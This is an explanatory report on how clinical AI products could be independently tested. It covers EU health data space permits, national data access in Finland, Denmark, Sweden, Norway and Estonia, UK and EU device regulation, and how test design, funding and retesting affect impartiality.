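Article 53 of the EU regulation lists the purposes for which a health data access body, the national authority that grants permits, may give an applicant access to records. These include scientific research, which covers "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" in medical devices and AI systems. The research must contribute to public health or health technology assessment, or help keep care, medicines or devices safe and of high quality, and it must aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals.

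Companies can apply for this purpose too. *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026), by the European Commission's health department (DG SANTE), explains that research can be for profit and includes evaluating existing algorithms and products. The department's answers are preliminary views, and the Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation, but on this point the department is quoting the regulation's introduction.

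Public authorities can also apply for records to keep care and medical devices safe, or to carry out regulatory work. They may have someone else process the records, so a device regulator could commission a university to run a test.

Article 54 bans several uses:

- making decisions that harm people, based on their health data
- discriminating against people in jobs, insurance or credit
- advertising or marketing
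- developing products that may harm people or society
- activities that conflict with a country's ethical rules.

An insurer therefore could not test a model that predicts which people will have high healthcare costs in order to raise their premiums, but a hospital could test the same model to decide whom to offer preventive care.

The advertising ban is harder to apply. A company may not use the records to produce marketing material, but it must publish the results of a permitted test. It is unclear whether the company could later quote a good score in an advertisement. TEHDAS2's *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (2026) covers allowed and prohibited purposes.

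These rules do not require the evaluator to be independent. A manufacturer can apply to test its own product, so a permit is not evidence that the test was impartial.

### When the rules start

The rules on purposes, banned uses, permits, opt-outs, publication and downloads all start on the same day in 2029. For some types of data, they start two years later.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Each country must have named its access bodies. The Commission must have set the requirements for secure processing environments (SPEs) and the application forms. |
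| 26 March 2029 | Evaluators can apply for most types of data, including health records, disease registers and data from medical devices. |
| 26 March 2031 | Evaluators can also apply for genetic data, clinical trial data, research cohorts, and data on behaviour and social circumstances. |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can apply to join HealthData@EU, the system that will connect the national access bodies. |

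An evaluator may have to wait until 2031 to request lifestyle information that a country keeps outside its health records. The delay could matter for models that use this information, such as Delphi-2M, which ran without smoking and drinking data in Denmark because the national registers had none.

The Commission was still preparing the technical rules in late 2026. It invited comments on a draft implementing regulation for HealthData@EU from 1 to 29 September, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026).

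### Finding the data and applying

Suppose a Finnish university wants to test a company's heart failure model in April 2029. The team starts with the national dataset catalogue, which describes the source, scope and main characteristics of each collection. Some collections will also have a quality label that covers completeness, accuracy and how well the data represent the population.

The label will be compulsory only if public money paid for collecting the data. DG SANTE gives the example of a hospital that receives public money to treat patients. Its records are a by-product of treatment, so the label is optional. The team may therefore have to check for itself how complete the records are.

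The application must name everyone who will see the records and explain the expected benefit. It must also describe the data, the safeguards, and the time, software and computing power needed. The regulation has no separate procedure for bringing in a model, so the team should describe the model in the application, along with any graphics processors it needs.

The access body may open only the data necessary for the stated purpose. A risk score with ten inputs can easily meet this requirement. A language model that reads whole histories is a harder case because the team has to explain why it needs every diagnosis, prescription and note. The team would also have to justify the number of patients. A calculation like the one in the London eye-screening test, which showed how many cases were needed from each ethnic group, would be a good justification.

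The access body must publish the application soon after receiving it, and must publish its decision within 30 working days of making it. If it refuses, it must publish the reasons. In the Foresight dispute, GPs' leaders complained that they had not known about the project. These publication rules would make doctors less likely to be unaware of a project, but they do not require anyone to consult doctors or patients first.

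### How long a permit can take

| Step | Ordinary limit | Limit with extensions |
|---|---|---|
| The access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hospitals and other data holders hand over the records | 3 months | 6 months |
| The access body prepares the records and opens the SPE | 2 months | The access body can set a later date |
| Total | 8 months | At least 14 months |

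If the Finnish team files a complete application on 1 April 2029, it should have the records by 1 December. If both extensions apply, it will wait until June 2030 or later. These dates are based on legal deadlines, and nobody can know whether access bodies will meet them until the system opens. Access bodies can fine a data holder for each day it is late, but the regulation sets no comparable daily fine for an access body that misses its own deadline.

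Countries may also create a simplified procedure for trusted data holders, such as a registry with its own SPE and enough expertise to assess applications. The holder has two months to recommend a decision, and the access body then has two months to make it. The total of four months is one month longer than the ordinary limit, but the procedure could save time afterwards because the holder already has the records it will provide.

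A team with a simple, published risk score might not need a permit. It could instead file a health data request describing the statistics it wants, and would receive only an anonymous table. The access body has three months to assess the request and should, where possible, answer within another three. The regulation does not specify whether the access body would have to run an applicant's model to produce the table. The team would not see individual cases, so this route would be a poor fit for a medication review.

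### Fees and new data

Fees must reflect the cost of providing the data and must not restrict competition. The access body must give the team an estimate before it issues the permit. If the price is too high, the team can withdraw and pay only for work already done. Countries may offer lower fees to public bodies, university researchers and very small companies.

The Commission has not yet set common principles for fees. TEHDAS2 recommends basing fees on the actual cost of the service and centralising billing to reduce paperwork, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Health Data Space Regulation and TEHDAS2 lay down a new roadmap* (2026).

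A permit can last up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once by up to another ten. Only public sector bodies and EU institutions can have regular updates of the data written into their permit. According to DG SANTE, everyone else needs a new permit for new data. A company or private institute that wants fresh test cases every year to guard against contamination would therefore have to apply again each year, and could wait eight months or more each time.

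The access body must delete the records from the SPE within six months after the permit ends, but the team can ask it to keep the formula that created the dataset. The formula would help a later evaluator rebuild the test, although opt-outs and corrections to the records could change the result.

### Running the model and releasing the score

Only people named in the permit may enter the SPE, and they may not show the records to any third party that the permit does not mention. The company's engineers therefore cannot look at a patient's record to find out why their software crashed. If the team used a commercial cloud-based language model, the permit would have to cover the cloud company too.

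Access bodies must normally process personal health records in the EU. They may do so in another country only if the Commission has decided that the country's data protection is adequate. A cloud service that receives prompts from an SPE would presumably have to meet the same condition.

The team may download only non-personal data, and the access body must review each download. Summary scores would usually pass easily. Example cases like those from Cheshire and Merseyside would be harder to release, because the access body would have to be satisfied that each one was anonymous.

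The evaluator may also learn something important about a patient. Suppose a panel of doctors reviews some of the model's false alarms and agrees that one woman has untreated heart failure. The evaluator must report this to the access body, which tells the organisation that supplied her record. That organisation then informs her or her doctor, under conditions set by national law. People can ask not to receive such news.

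This duty could become unmanageable if every flag counted as a significant finding, because a model might flag thousands of people, most of them wrongly. The TEHDAS2 project has written guidance on notifying patients. The regulation also tasks a board of national representatives with helping users decide which findings are clinically significant.

### The duty to publish

Evaluators must publish their results within 18 months of finishing their work in the SPE, and the access body must also make the results available. This applies to companies testing their own products as well as to universities, so a manufacturer could not lawfully keep a bad result secret.

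Enforcement is weaker for failure to publish than for misuse of data. Using records for a banned purpose, taking personal data out of the SPE or trying to identify patients can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Failure to publish is not on the regulation's list of breaches with set maximum fines, but the access body could still exclude the company from health data for up to five years, and countries can set their own penalties. A company that ignored the access body's orders could also face the €20 million or 4% fine.

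The regulation does not specify how detailed the published results must be. A company might report one overall figure and leave out the score for a small ethnic group. An access body could prevent this by listing the required results as a condition of the permit.

The 18 months are also a long time for software. If the Finnish team gets its records on 1 December 2029 and tests the model for six months, it has until 1 December 2031 to publish. By then, the model could be more than two and a half years old.

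### A test in two countries

If the team also wants to test the model on Danish records, it can file a single application through the Finnish access body, the Danish one or the Commission's central service, which forwards it to both countries. Each country still makes its own decision. Denmark may recognise a Finnish permit but does not have to, so the team could end up with records from only one country or have to wait for the slower of the two.

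If both agree, the team could run the same software in a Finnish SPE and a Danish one, then add up the anonymous counts. Alternatively, the two countries could ask the Commission to host the records together in its own SPE, which would make it easier to calculate an overall AUROC. The Commission may provide one but has no duty to.

The team should plan for approval in only some countries. For example, it could state in its protocol that it will publish the Finnish result even if Denmark refuses. Otherwise, the company might argue that an unfavourable test was incomplete.

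### Applicants and models from outside the EU

A British university will be able to apply in 2029 only if the Commission has decided that the UK gives EU applicants access to its own health data on terms no more restrictive than the EU's. A second route opens in 2035, when the UK could apply to connect to HealthData@EU.

The university could work with an EU partner that makes the application. If British researchers then logged in from the UK, they would also have to satisfy the EU's rules on sending personal data abroad.

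These limits apply to the applicant rather than the product, so a Finnish university could test an American company's model if the company agreed and the SPE could run it.

### Whose records may be missing

From 2029, anyone in the EU will be able to opt out of the reuse of their health data under the EHDS without giving a reason, and to reverse that choice later. An opt-out affects only permits that an access body approves afterwards. If someone opts out ten days after the Finnish team gets its permit, their record stays in the test. DG SANTE explains that removing the record would change the results and make the analysis impossible to check.

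This helps an evaluator who wants to compare several models under one permit, because all of them will be tested on the same patients. A second team with a later permit would get a slightly different group. An opt-out also has no effect on a dataset if neither the data holder nor the access body can tell which record belongs to the person.

Countries may let public health authorities, and organisations working for them, use the records of people who have opted out. The authority must show that it cannot obtain the data in time by other means, and the purpose must be important enough. A test commissioned by a public authority could therefore cover more of the population than a company's own test of the same model. It could also anger people who thought they had refused.

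Data from very small providers may also be missing, because the duty to share data does not cover microenterprises, which under EU rules have fewer than ten staff, unless a country includes them. Many family doctors work in practices of that size. Where a national system already collects copies of their patients' records, those records would still be available, because the organisation running that system would be the data holder.

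### Finland

Finland already has a national permit authority, Findata, which works under the country's 2019 act on the secondary use of health and social data. When a project needs records from several holders, Findata decides whether to grant the permit. If one public organisation holds all the records the evaluator needs, that organisation can make the decision itself.

Kapseli is Findata's own secure environment. Researchers can also use other environments that have passed an audit, such as CSC's secure desktop. CSC's desktop would suit large models better than Kapseli if its planned link to a supercomputer works.

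The act, as Finland's parliament passed it in 2019, gave Findata three months to decide on a complete application, with a possible extension, and normally 60 working days after that to deliver the data. Researchers could get records on individuals, but applicants for development and innovation purposes could get only aggregated statistics. A company that wanted to evaluate its product on individual records therefore had to show that the work was scientific research. The EHDS puts scientific research in the same category as development and innovation.

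In the closest national precedent, Yu and colleagues applied Swedish suicide-risk models to Finnish registers. These were short formulas that the team had built itself, so nobody had to keep them secret. The test of 14 open-weight language models on Finnish notes used more demanding software, but it ran in one hospital region's secure environment. Neither study shows that Kapseli could run a company's secret model.

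### Denmark

Danish researchers can work on national registers through remote servers at Statistics Denmark. The Danish Health Data Authority has long offered a similar service for health registers. Foreign researchers have traditionally needed to work through an authorised Danish institution, which takes responsibility for them. The registers hold diagnoses, prescriptions and similar coded data. An evaluator who needs scans or clinical notes has to go through the regions that run the hospitals.

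Denmark has the best precedent of the five countries for bringing a complex outside model to national records, because Delphi-2M was tested under Statistics Denmark's security rules.

A company would face a harder negotiation than the Delphi-2M team, which ran its own model and so did not have to hide the weights from the evaluators. The model was also small compared with today's language models and needed only lists of coded diagnoses.

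### Sweden

Sweden has no single authority that can grant access to all the records an evaluator might want. The National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen) holds the national patient register. Statistics Sweden offers remote access to its own data through its MONA system. The 21 regions hold hospital notes and images. Research on sensitive personal data also needs approval from the Swedish Ethical Review Authority, and each data holder then decides whether to release its records.

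On 26 June 2026 the Swedish government gave Socialstyrelsen, the Swedish eHealth Agency and the Health and Social Care Inspectorate new tasks to prepare for the EHDS (Regeringskansliet's *Tre myndigheter får nya uppdrag för att förbereda Sveriges arbete med hälsodata* (2026)). On 8 September it sent parliament a bill for a new law on health data registers, which is meant to provide better information for following up and developing care (Regeringskansliet's *Ny lag om hälsodataregister ska ge bättre förutsättningar för uppföljning och utveckling* (2026)). Better registers would help with testing risk models, but less with testing image readers, because the regions hold the images.

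Sweden has already hosted tests of image-reading AI on VAI-B, the purpose-built mammography platform, but this required a funded project with many partners. A single EHDS application could replace some of the negotiation with separate data holders, though each holder would still have to prepare its images.

### Norway

The EHDS can apply in Norway through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, which extends many EU laws to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. DG SANTE describes the regulation as relevant to the EEA, so the secretariat of the non-EU members starts a process to add it to the agreement. The rules will apply in Norway once that process is complete.

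Meanwhile, the health ministry opened a consultation on a new Norwegian EHDS law on 8 June 2026 and asked for replies by 28 September (Helse- og omsorgsdepartementet, *Høring*, 2026). If the EEA process takes longer than expected, a Norwegian university might temporarily have to apply for Swedish or Finnish records as an outsider, as a British university would.

For now, researchers apply for national register data through Helsedataservice, part of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. They usually analyse the data in secure environments that universities run, such as the University of Oslo's TSD. Health research projects also generally need approval from a regional ethics committee.

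Helsedataservice already meets many of the requirements for a coordinating access body, but its role, staffing, capacity and technical systems need further development. Norway may name more than one access body.

Preparing the data could cost far more than running the permit office. TU's *Nytt helseregelverk i EU kan koste norske kommuner dyrt* reports an estimate by the consultancy Menon Economics that Norway could spend up to 3.3 billion kroner by 2029. Municipalities would pay between 656 million and 1.6 billion kroner in the first phase, partly to adapt their record systems and train staff. KS, the municipalities' association, commissioned the estimate and has an interest in showing that its members need money. But the wide range also reflects uncertainty about how much old software municipalities will have to change.

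Norway's health minister has called the EHDS one of the most concrete projects for dealing with the problems AI raises in health care. The country also has a strong test archive in BreastScreen Norway. However, Hovda and colleagues did not state where they ran the software, so their study does not establish that a national secure environment would accept a company's software.

### Estonia

An evaluator in Estonia could work with three different sources of data, each with its own rules.

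The state agency TEHIK runs the **national health information system**, the live system that doctors use. The system is mainly for patient care, so researchers normally work on an extract of its data.

The **Estonian Biobank** at the University of Tartu holds samples and linked health data from volunteers. A separate law on human genes research governs it. Under the EHDS, applicants will be able to request health data from biobanks starting in 2029 and genetic data starting in 2031. Estonia may add stricter safeguards for both.

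**Research copies** combine records from several sources for analysis. One of them, EST-Health-30 at the University of Tartu, is the most suitable for testing a risk model or a language model that reads Estonian, because it represents people who never volunteered for research.

Each source requires separate permission. A team with access to the biobank, for instance, would still need approval to test its model on EST-Health-30. An ethics committee must also review research that uses sensitive records without the patients' consent.

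The University of Tartu already provides an SPE and has experience with national data, so it could be a candidate for trusted data holder status if Estonia adopts that procedure. Detrois and colleagues mainly took Estonian scores abroad in their cross-border test, so their work does not show how an outside company would bring its model to Tartu.

### The five countries compared

The table shows the arrangements for national data before the EHDS permit system opens. The precedents are models that researchers tested on data from outside the places where the models were built.

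| | Who grants access now | Secure environment | Closest precedent | Planned or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finland** | Findata, or the data holder if there is only one | Kapseli or another audited environment | Swedish suicide-risk models on national registers | EHDS permits from 2029; CSC's link to a supercomputer |
| **Denmark** | Statistics Denmark and the health data authority for registers; regions for hospital records | Remote servers run by the national authorities | Delphi-2M on national registers | EHDS permits from 2029 |
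| **Sweden** | Each data holder, after ethical approval | MONA for Statistics Sweden's data; no single environment for all health records | Commercial mammogram readers on VAI-B, a purpose-built platform | EHDS permits from 2029; bill on health data registers |
| **Norway** | Helsedataservice for national registers | Secure environments at universities | A certified mammogram reader on the national screening archive; environment not stated | EEA adoption of the EHDS; national law; number of access bodies |
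| **Estonia** | Depends on whether the data come from the national system, the biobank or a research copy | University of Tartu's SPE for EST-Health-30 | Estonian scores tested abroad, not foreign models tested in Estonia | EHDS permits from 2029; possible extra safeguards for biobank data |

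## Would regulators use the results, and who would keep the tests independent?

A manufacturer can use results from a trusted research environment (TRE) as part of its evidence that a clinical AI product is fit for sale, but neither UK nor EU law requires an independent test. A company that expects a poor score can therefore refuse to take part, unless the hospitals and screening programmes that might buy its product insist. The organisation hosting a test may also depend on AI companies for part of its income, which makes independence harder to protect.

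### What a manufacturer must show before sale

Software is legally a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The UK and the EU both sort most devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. The manufacturer of an ordinary class I device declares that it meets the requirements, and nobody else has to check before it goes on sale. For the higher classes, the manufacturer pays an outside organisation to check its evidence. These organisations are called approved bodies in the UK and notified bodies in the EU.

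In every class, the manufacturer must write a clinical evaluation, which sets out the evidence that the product is safe and performs as claimed. For example, a company that sells software for finding strokes in brain scans could test it on scans from two hospitals it chose, analyse the results itself and add published studies of similar products. A notified body would examine the methods and might ask for more evidence, but it would not normally run the software on scans the company had never seen.

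EU law does require independent testing of some other products. Designated laboratories check the performance of the riskiest diagnostic tests, such as those that screen donated blood for HIV. EU law has no equivalent requirement for AI that reads scans or predicts illness.

### New rules in the UK

Device law in Great Britain still follows older EU directives, which put much software in class I. In September 2025 the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an advisory commission on AI. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the commission's view that many manufacturers classify their own AI products as class I, which leaves the risks and benefits poorly understood. In a consultation, 61% of respondents called the current requirements for clinical evidence insufficient, although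 people who answer consultations are rarely typical of the public.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares one of the main proposals to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision, and the manufacturer would get fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. The commission also wants lifelong monitoring of AI devices, safety information that the public can search, and stronger enforcement powers.

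The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to its *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The MHRA promised draft guidance on product updates by December 2026. In 2027 it will consult on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

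Tests in TREs would fit these plans. Supervised use exposes patients to a model's mistakes, so the MHRA could reasonably ask for a test on stored records first. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* proposed independent testing environments and benchmark datasets to the commission. But the MHRA's summary of the final recommendations has more about monitoring products in use than about testing them beforehand.

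Separate draft regulations, published in May 2026, would bring Great Britain closer to EU device law and require stronger evidence, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*. But they may leave a large gap. Patient Safety Learning (2026), summarising a *Health Service Journal* article, warns that a company could certify its own chatbot for treating severe mental health problems as a device in the same class as a walking stick.

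Great Britain also accepts many devices with a CE mark, and MHRA's *Implementation of the future regulations* describes a consultation on accepting them indefinitely. If the UK required an independent test only for products that go through its own approval system, companies could avoid the test by getting a CE mark instead.

### The AI Airlock

The AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the MHRA and developers work out how existing rules apply to new products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven of 51 applications, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Four of the seven products went only through simulation workshops, which are round-table discussions.

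The Airlock is not an independent evaluation, because each developer wrote its own case study. The MHRA states on its *AI Airlock* page that the programme's reports are not formal guidance. A third phase opened in October 2026 with £3.6 million in public funding over three years. It focuses on oversight of products after sale.

The second phase did produce useful evidence about testing. TORTUS, a product that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, had a safeguard against users who try to manipulate the language model. The safeguard worked well in virtual tests but made no significant difference in real use, because clinicians were not trying to manipulate the model. A test built from artificial cases would have overstated the safeguard's practical benefit.

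The MHRA's report also says that a benchmark dataset for regulatory assessment must be independent of the manufacturer's development process. A national TRE could hold such a dataset. Panakeia, a company whose software analyses images of tumour tissue, proposed that a national dataset should include borderline cases and reflect differences between laboratories. The MHRA warns that a dataset can become outdated, and that developers may tune their products to it. Nobody has settled who would maintain one.

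### The EU's device regulation and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so a notified body must check the evidence. But the manufacturer chooses the test data.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes medical devices that need a notified body's approval. The developer must use suitable data, test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The developer can choose the thresholds and run the tests itself, so the AI Act does not require an independent test either.

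These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage of patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

The duties for medical devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would also stop most of the AI Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

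### Which language models fall outside device law

OpenAI offers gpt-oss-120b, the model from the Cheshire and Merseyside study, as a general tool, so the model itself is not a medical device. A company that builds it into a program and sells that program for finding dangerous prescriptions becomes the manufacturer of a device, even though the weights are identical, because the intended purpose is different. EU law defines that purpose mainly by the label, the instructions and the sales material.

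A general chatbot can therefore answer thousands of medical questions a day without anyone assessing it as a medical device. The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the training process, but these do not include clinical testing. Some products made for doctors also fall outside device law. HTN reports that, under MHRA guidance, tools intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters, or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices.

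A product can go beyond its intended purpose without anyone changing it. About 39% of TORTUS's real-world notes showed signs of content outside its stated purpose without active guardrails, compared with 20% with them. A product that adds a diagnosis the doctor never made to a summary is acting as a diagnostic tool, regardless of its label. The MHRA notes that a disclaimer does not prevent this.

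Personal detail can also turn general advice into medical advice. Participants in an Airlock workshop accepted general tips on diet and exercise as wellness support, but became less comfortable when a weight-loss product explained a particular patient's blood results.

An evaluator can test any of these models, whatever its legal status. But if a product is not a medical device, the MHRA has no power to demand the results, so a test depends on the company's consent or on pressure from buyers.

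### Why a company might refuse to take part

Only 8 of the 25 companies invited to the London eye-screening test took part. Some of the other 17 may have feared a bad score and others may have lacked the staff to adapt their software, but a hospital cannot tell which reason kept a given company out.

In theory, sceptical buyers could solve this problem through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five products detect 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% of cases, and each company knows its own figure. Hospitals assume that any untested product is average for the untested group. That average starts at 85%, so the two best companies gain by being tested. The average of the remaining three is 80%, so the company at 85% gains by being tested too. The average then falls to 77.5%, and the company at 80% has the same reason to take the test. Only the worst product remains untested, and hospitals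 know it is the worst.

The process can stop early if testing is expensive. If companies take part only when they expect to gain at least 3 percentage points, the one at 80% will stay out because it would gain only 2.5. Hospitals would then treat the two untested products as equally good. The London test required months of preparation, so a company could easily decide that the gain was too small. Companies may also not know how well their products will perform on unfamiliar patients.

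Evaluators can put more pressure on companies to take part by publishing the list of those they invited and each one's answer. The standard software interface that the London team wanted would also reduce the cost.

### Should testing be voluntary or compulsory?

Voluntary testing can start without a new law, and the London study shows that some companies will let their results be published under their own names. But an evaluator who needs companies' goodwill may have to make concessions to them. The published Swedish mammogram results did not identify which product was which, and the NHS published no performance figures from its COVID-19 test. Voluntary tests are also the least likely to include the worst products.

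Buyers can require independent testing. If a national screening programme accepted bids only from companies that had taken an independent test, a company that refused could not win the contract. A buyer also knows which patients and equipment the product will be used with, and can set the threshold to suit its staff. If every hospital ran its own test, however, a small company would spend its time repeating the same installation, so buyers would do better to share one test and add a short local check. Requirements from NHS buyers would not cover chatbots that patients choose for themselves, or products sold only to private clinics.

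Regulators could cover every device on the market, including those sold to private clinics, and apply the same rules to all manufacturers. But the London test took three and a half years for eight systems, and a compulsory test for every product would create a long queue. Some products also serve too few patients to be tested this way. Eye2Gene, which helps to identify inherited eye diseases, took part in the Airlock partly because patients are scarce and genetic tests often fail to confirm the diagnosis. Companies could also aim only to meet a legal pass mark and never exceed it.

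Having buyers require the tests looks like the most practical way to start, particularly in screening, where one programme buys for many hospitals. The case for a legal requirement is strongest for products whose mistakes nobody would catch, such as an AI that clears scans without a person looking at them. An AI that flags extra cases for a radiologist poses less danger, and a compulsory test could delay it for little benefit.

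### Who chooses the task and the threshold

A company can get a flattering score from an honest test if it chooses what the test measures. Panakeia's case study introduced the "test replacement rate", the share of samples for which the AI gives a definite answer and could replace a further laboratory test. Suppose a similar product examines 100 samples that contain a certain marker, gives an answer for 70, and gets 68 right. Its sensitivity is 97% if the evaluator ignores the unanswered samples and 68% if they count as misses. A hospital needs both figures, along with the number of samples it would still have to send to the laboratory.

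The choice of reference standard can be just as important. Octopath, a system that looks for cancer in tissue samples, reportedly detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists. Molecular staining suggested that many of the additional cells were dividing. If pathologists set the reference standard, these detections would count as errors. But if the company could replace the reference standard after seeing the results, it could also explain away real errors.

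Clinicians and patients with no stake in any product should therefore choose the task, the reference standard and the smallest difference that matters, and publish them before the test. They should test the software at the threshold set in the version sold to hospitals. The company can check that its software is running correctly, as in London, but should have no say in the pass mark. The MHRA's report adds that thresholds need a clinical justification as well as a statistical one, because a statistically detectable difference may not matter to patients.

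### Who pays, and who may publish

Manufacturers already choose and pay the bodies that check their devices. A testing organisation funded in the same way would risk losing customers if it became known for giving low scores. Public funding avoids this problem but may end when a project does, as it did for the Swedish mammography platform. Hospitals could instead pay for the tests by subscription, since they benefit from unbiased results.

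If companies do pay, the evaluator can limit their influence by charging every company the same fee in advance, whatever the result. The evaluator, not the company, should also choose who marks the answers. Discounts for small companies would make the fee less likely to exclude them.

The evaluator's right to publish needs to be in the contract before anyone sees a score. The company might have 30 days to point out factual errors, but no right to block the results. If it withdraws after the software has run, the evaluator should still be free to publish. The European Health Data Space (EHDS) will legally require results to be published within 18 months. A UK evaluator would need to rely on the contract instead, which could set a much shorter deadline.

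### When the host has a stake in the result

Suppose a company pays a national data service £2 million a year to use its records for drug research, then submits an AI product to the service for testing, and the product performs badly. The payment could influence the service's managers even if nobody falsifies the results. They might delay publication, allow another attempt or describe the result more kindly than they would for a company that wasn't a customer.

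The Health Data Research Service (HDRS) could face this conflict once it depends on income from its users. Separating hosting from scoring, as the London test did, could reduce the problem. A national host could limit itself to running the software and checking outputs for privacy, while a separate organisation analysed and published the results. The host should also disclose what it earns from each company under test.

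That separation is not enough if the host helped to build the model. If NHS England shared the income from a model trained in its secure data environment (SDE), its staff would have a financial reason to want a good result, and the model might have been trained on the test patients' records. An outside team should then test the model on records from a different custodian. The same applies when a government unit develops the product, as the Incubator for AI did with its medication tool.

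### When an update should trigger a retest

A result applies to the version tested, but companies update their products often. Regulators currently ask whether a change is "significant", which is hard to judge for AI. Panakeia compared two versions of its software and found that the newer one performed better, with no change in intended purpose or risk. It concluded that current rules could cover such an update, but that clearer guidance would help.

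The MHRA favours predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer sets out the updates it expects to make, the tests each must pass and how it would reverse one that went wrong. An approved body reviews the plan once, which avoids a full reassessment for every update. The draft UK regulations would allow these plans only for products that an approved body oversees, so self-certified class I software would not qualify.

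NHS England tried the idea in the Airlock with Safe Summarisation, a tool that writes discharge summaries. The tool's plan covered changes to the model, its prompts and its reference data, and blocked any change that failed its checks. The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* raises the question of whether a plan could even cover replacing the underlying language model with a newer one. The team used synthetic data, so the work tested the procedure rather than the tool's safety for real patients.

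An independent evaluator could ask for a retest after any of these events:

- The company changes the model's weights, its prompts, its reference material or the flagging threshold.
- A hospital gives the product more independence, for example by no longer asking a clinician to confirm its answers. The model is the same, but its mistakes are more dangerous.
- The hospital replaces its scanners or changes how staff code diagnoses.
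- Monitoring shows that performance has fallen below a limit set in advance.
- A fixed period, such as two years, has passed since the last test.

Small changes need not mean repeating the whole test. The evaluator can run the old and new versions on the same patients and look at the cases where they disagree. Suppose the old version detects 900 of 1,000 people with a disease and the new one detects 905. The new version finds 35 people the old one missed, but misses 30 the old one found. The standard error of the difference is:

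√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Here b and c are the counts of the two kinds of disagreement, 35 and 30, and n is 1,000. The new version's sensitivity is 0.5 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. If the evaluator had tested the versions on two separate groups of 1,000, the margin would have been about 2.6 points.

Comparing the two versions case by case also reveals harm that doesn't show in the overall score. If all 30 newly missed patients came from hospitals with the same scanner, those hospitals should keep the old version, even though the new one scores slightly better overall. The evaluator can make this comparison on new cases only if the company can still supply the old version, so the original contract should require the company to keep the old version available.

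### Shared testing services that already exist

TEF-Health is an EU-backed network of hospitals, universities and testing institutes, led by the Charité hospital in Berlin. It began in 2023 with about €60 million from the EU and national governments. It offers testing services to developers of medical AI and robots, with reduced prices for small companies. Most of its customers are developers who want help bringing a product to market. The testing can improve their products, but a hospital choosing between several products needs results from a common test. Developers who each buy their own testing service will not normally produce those results.

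Medical laboratories use a system of checks that depends less on manufacturers. In external quality assessment, an organiser such as UK NEQAS sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results. The laboratories pay to take part and receive new samples regularly, so the checks continue after they have bought their equipment. Specialists at an Airlock workshop recommended this approach for detecting poor image quality that affects AI. Hospitals could similarly run their own copies of an AI product on a shared set of scans, but the scans would have to be safe to release from a TRE.

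The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a face recognition test that is closer to a permanent version of the London test. Developers submit software, and NIST runs it free of charge on images they have never seen and publishes the results under each developer's name. NIST also limits how often a developer can submit. In 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 or more.

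NIST's reference standard is simpler than most medical ones because two photographs either show the same person or they do not. A medical service would also often have to pay clinicians to label new cases.
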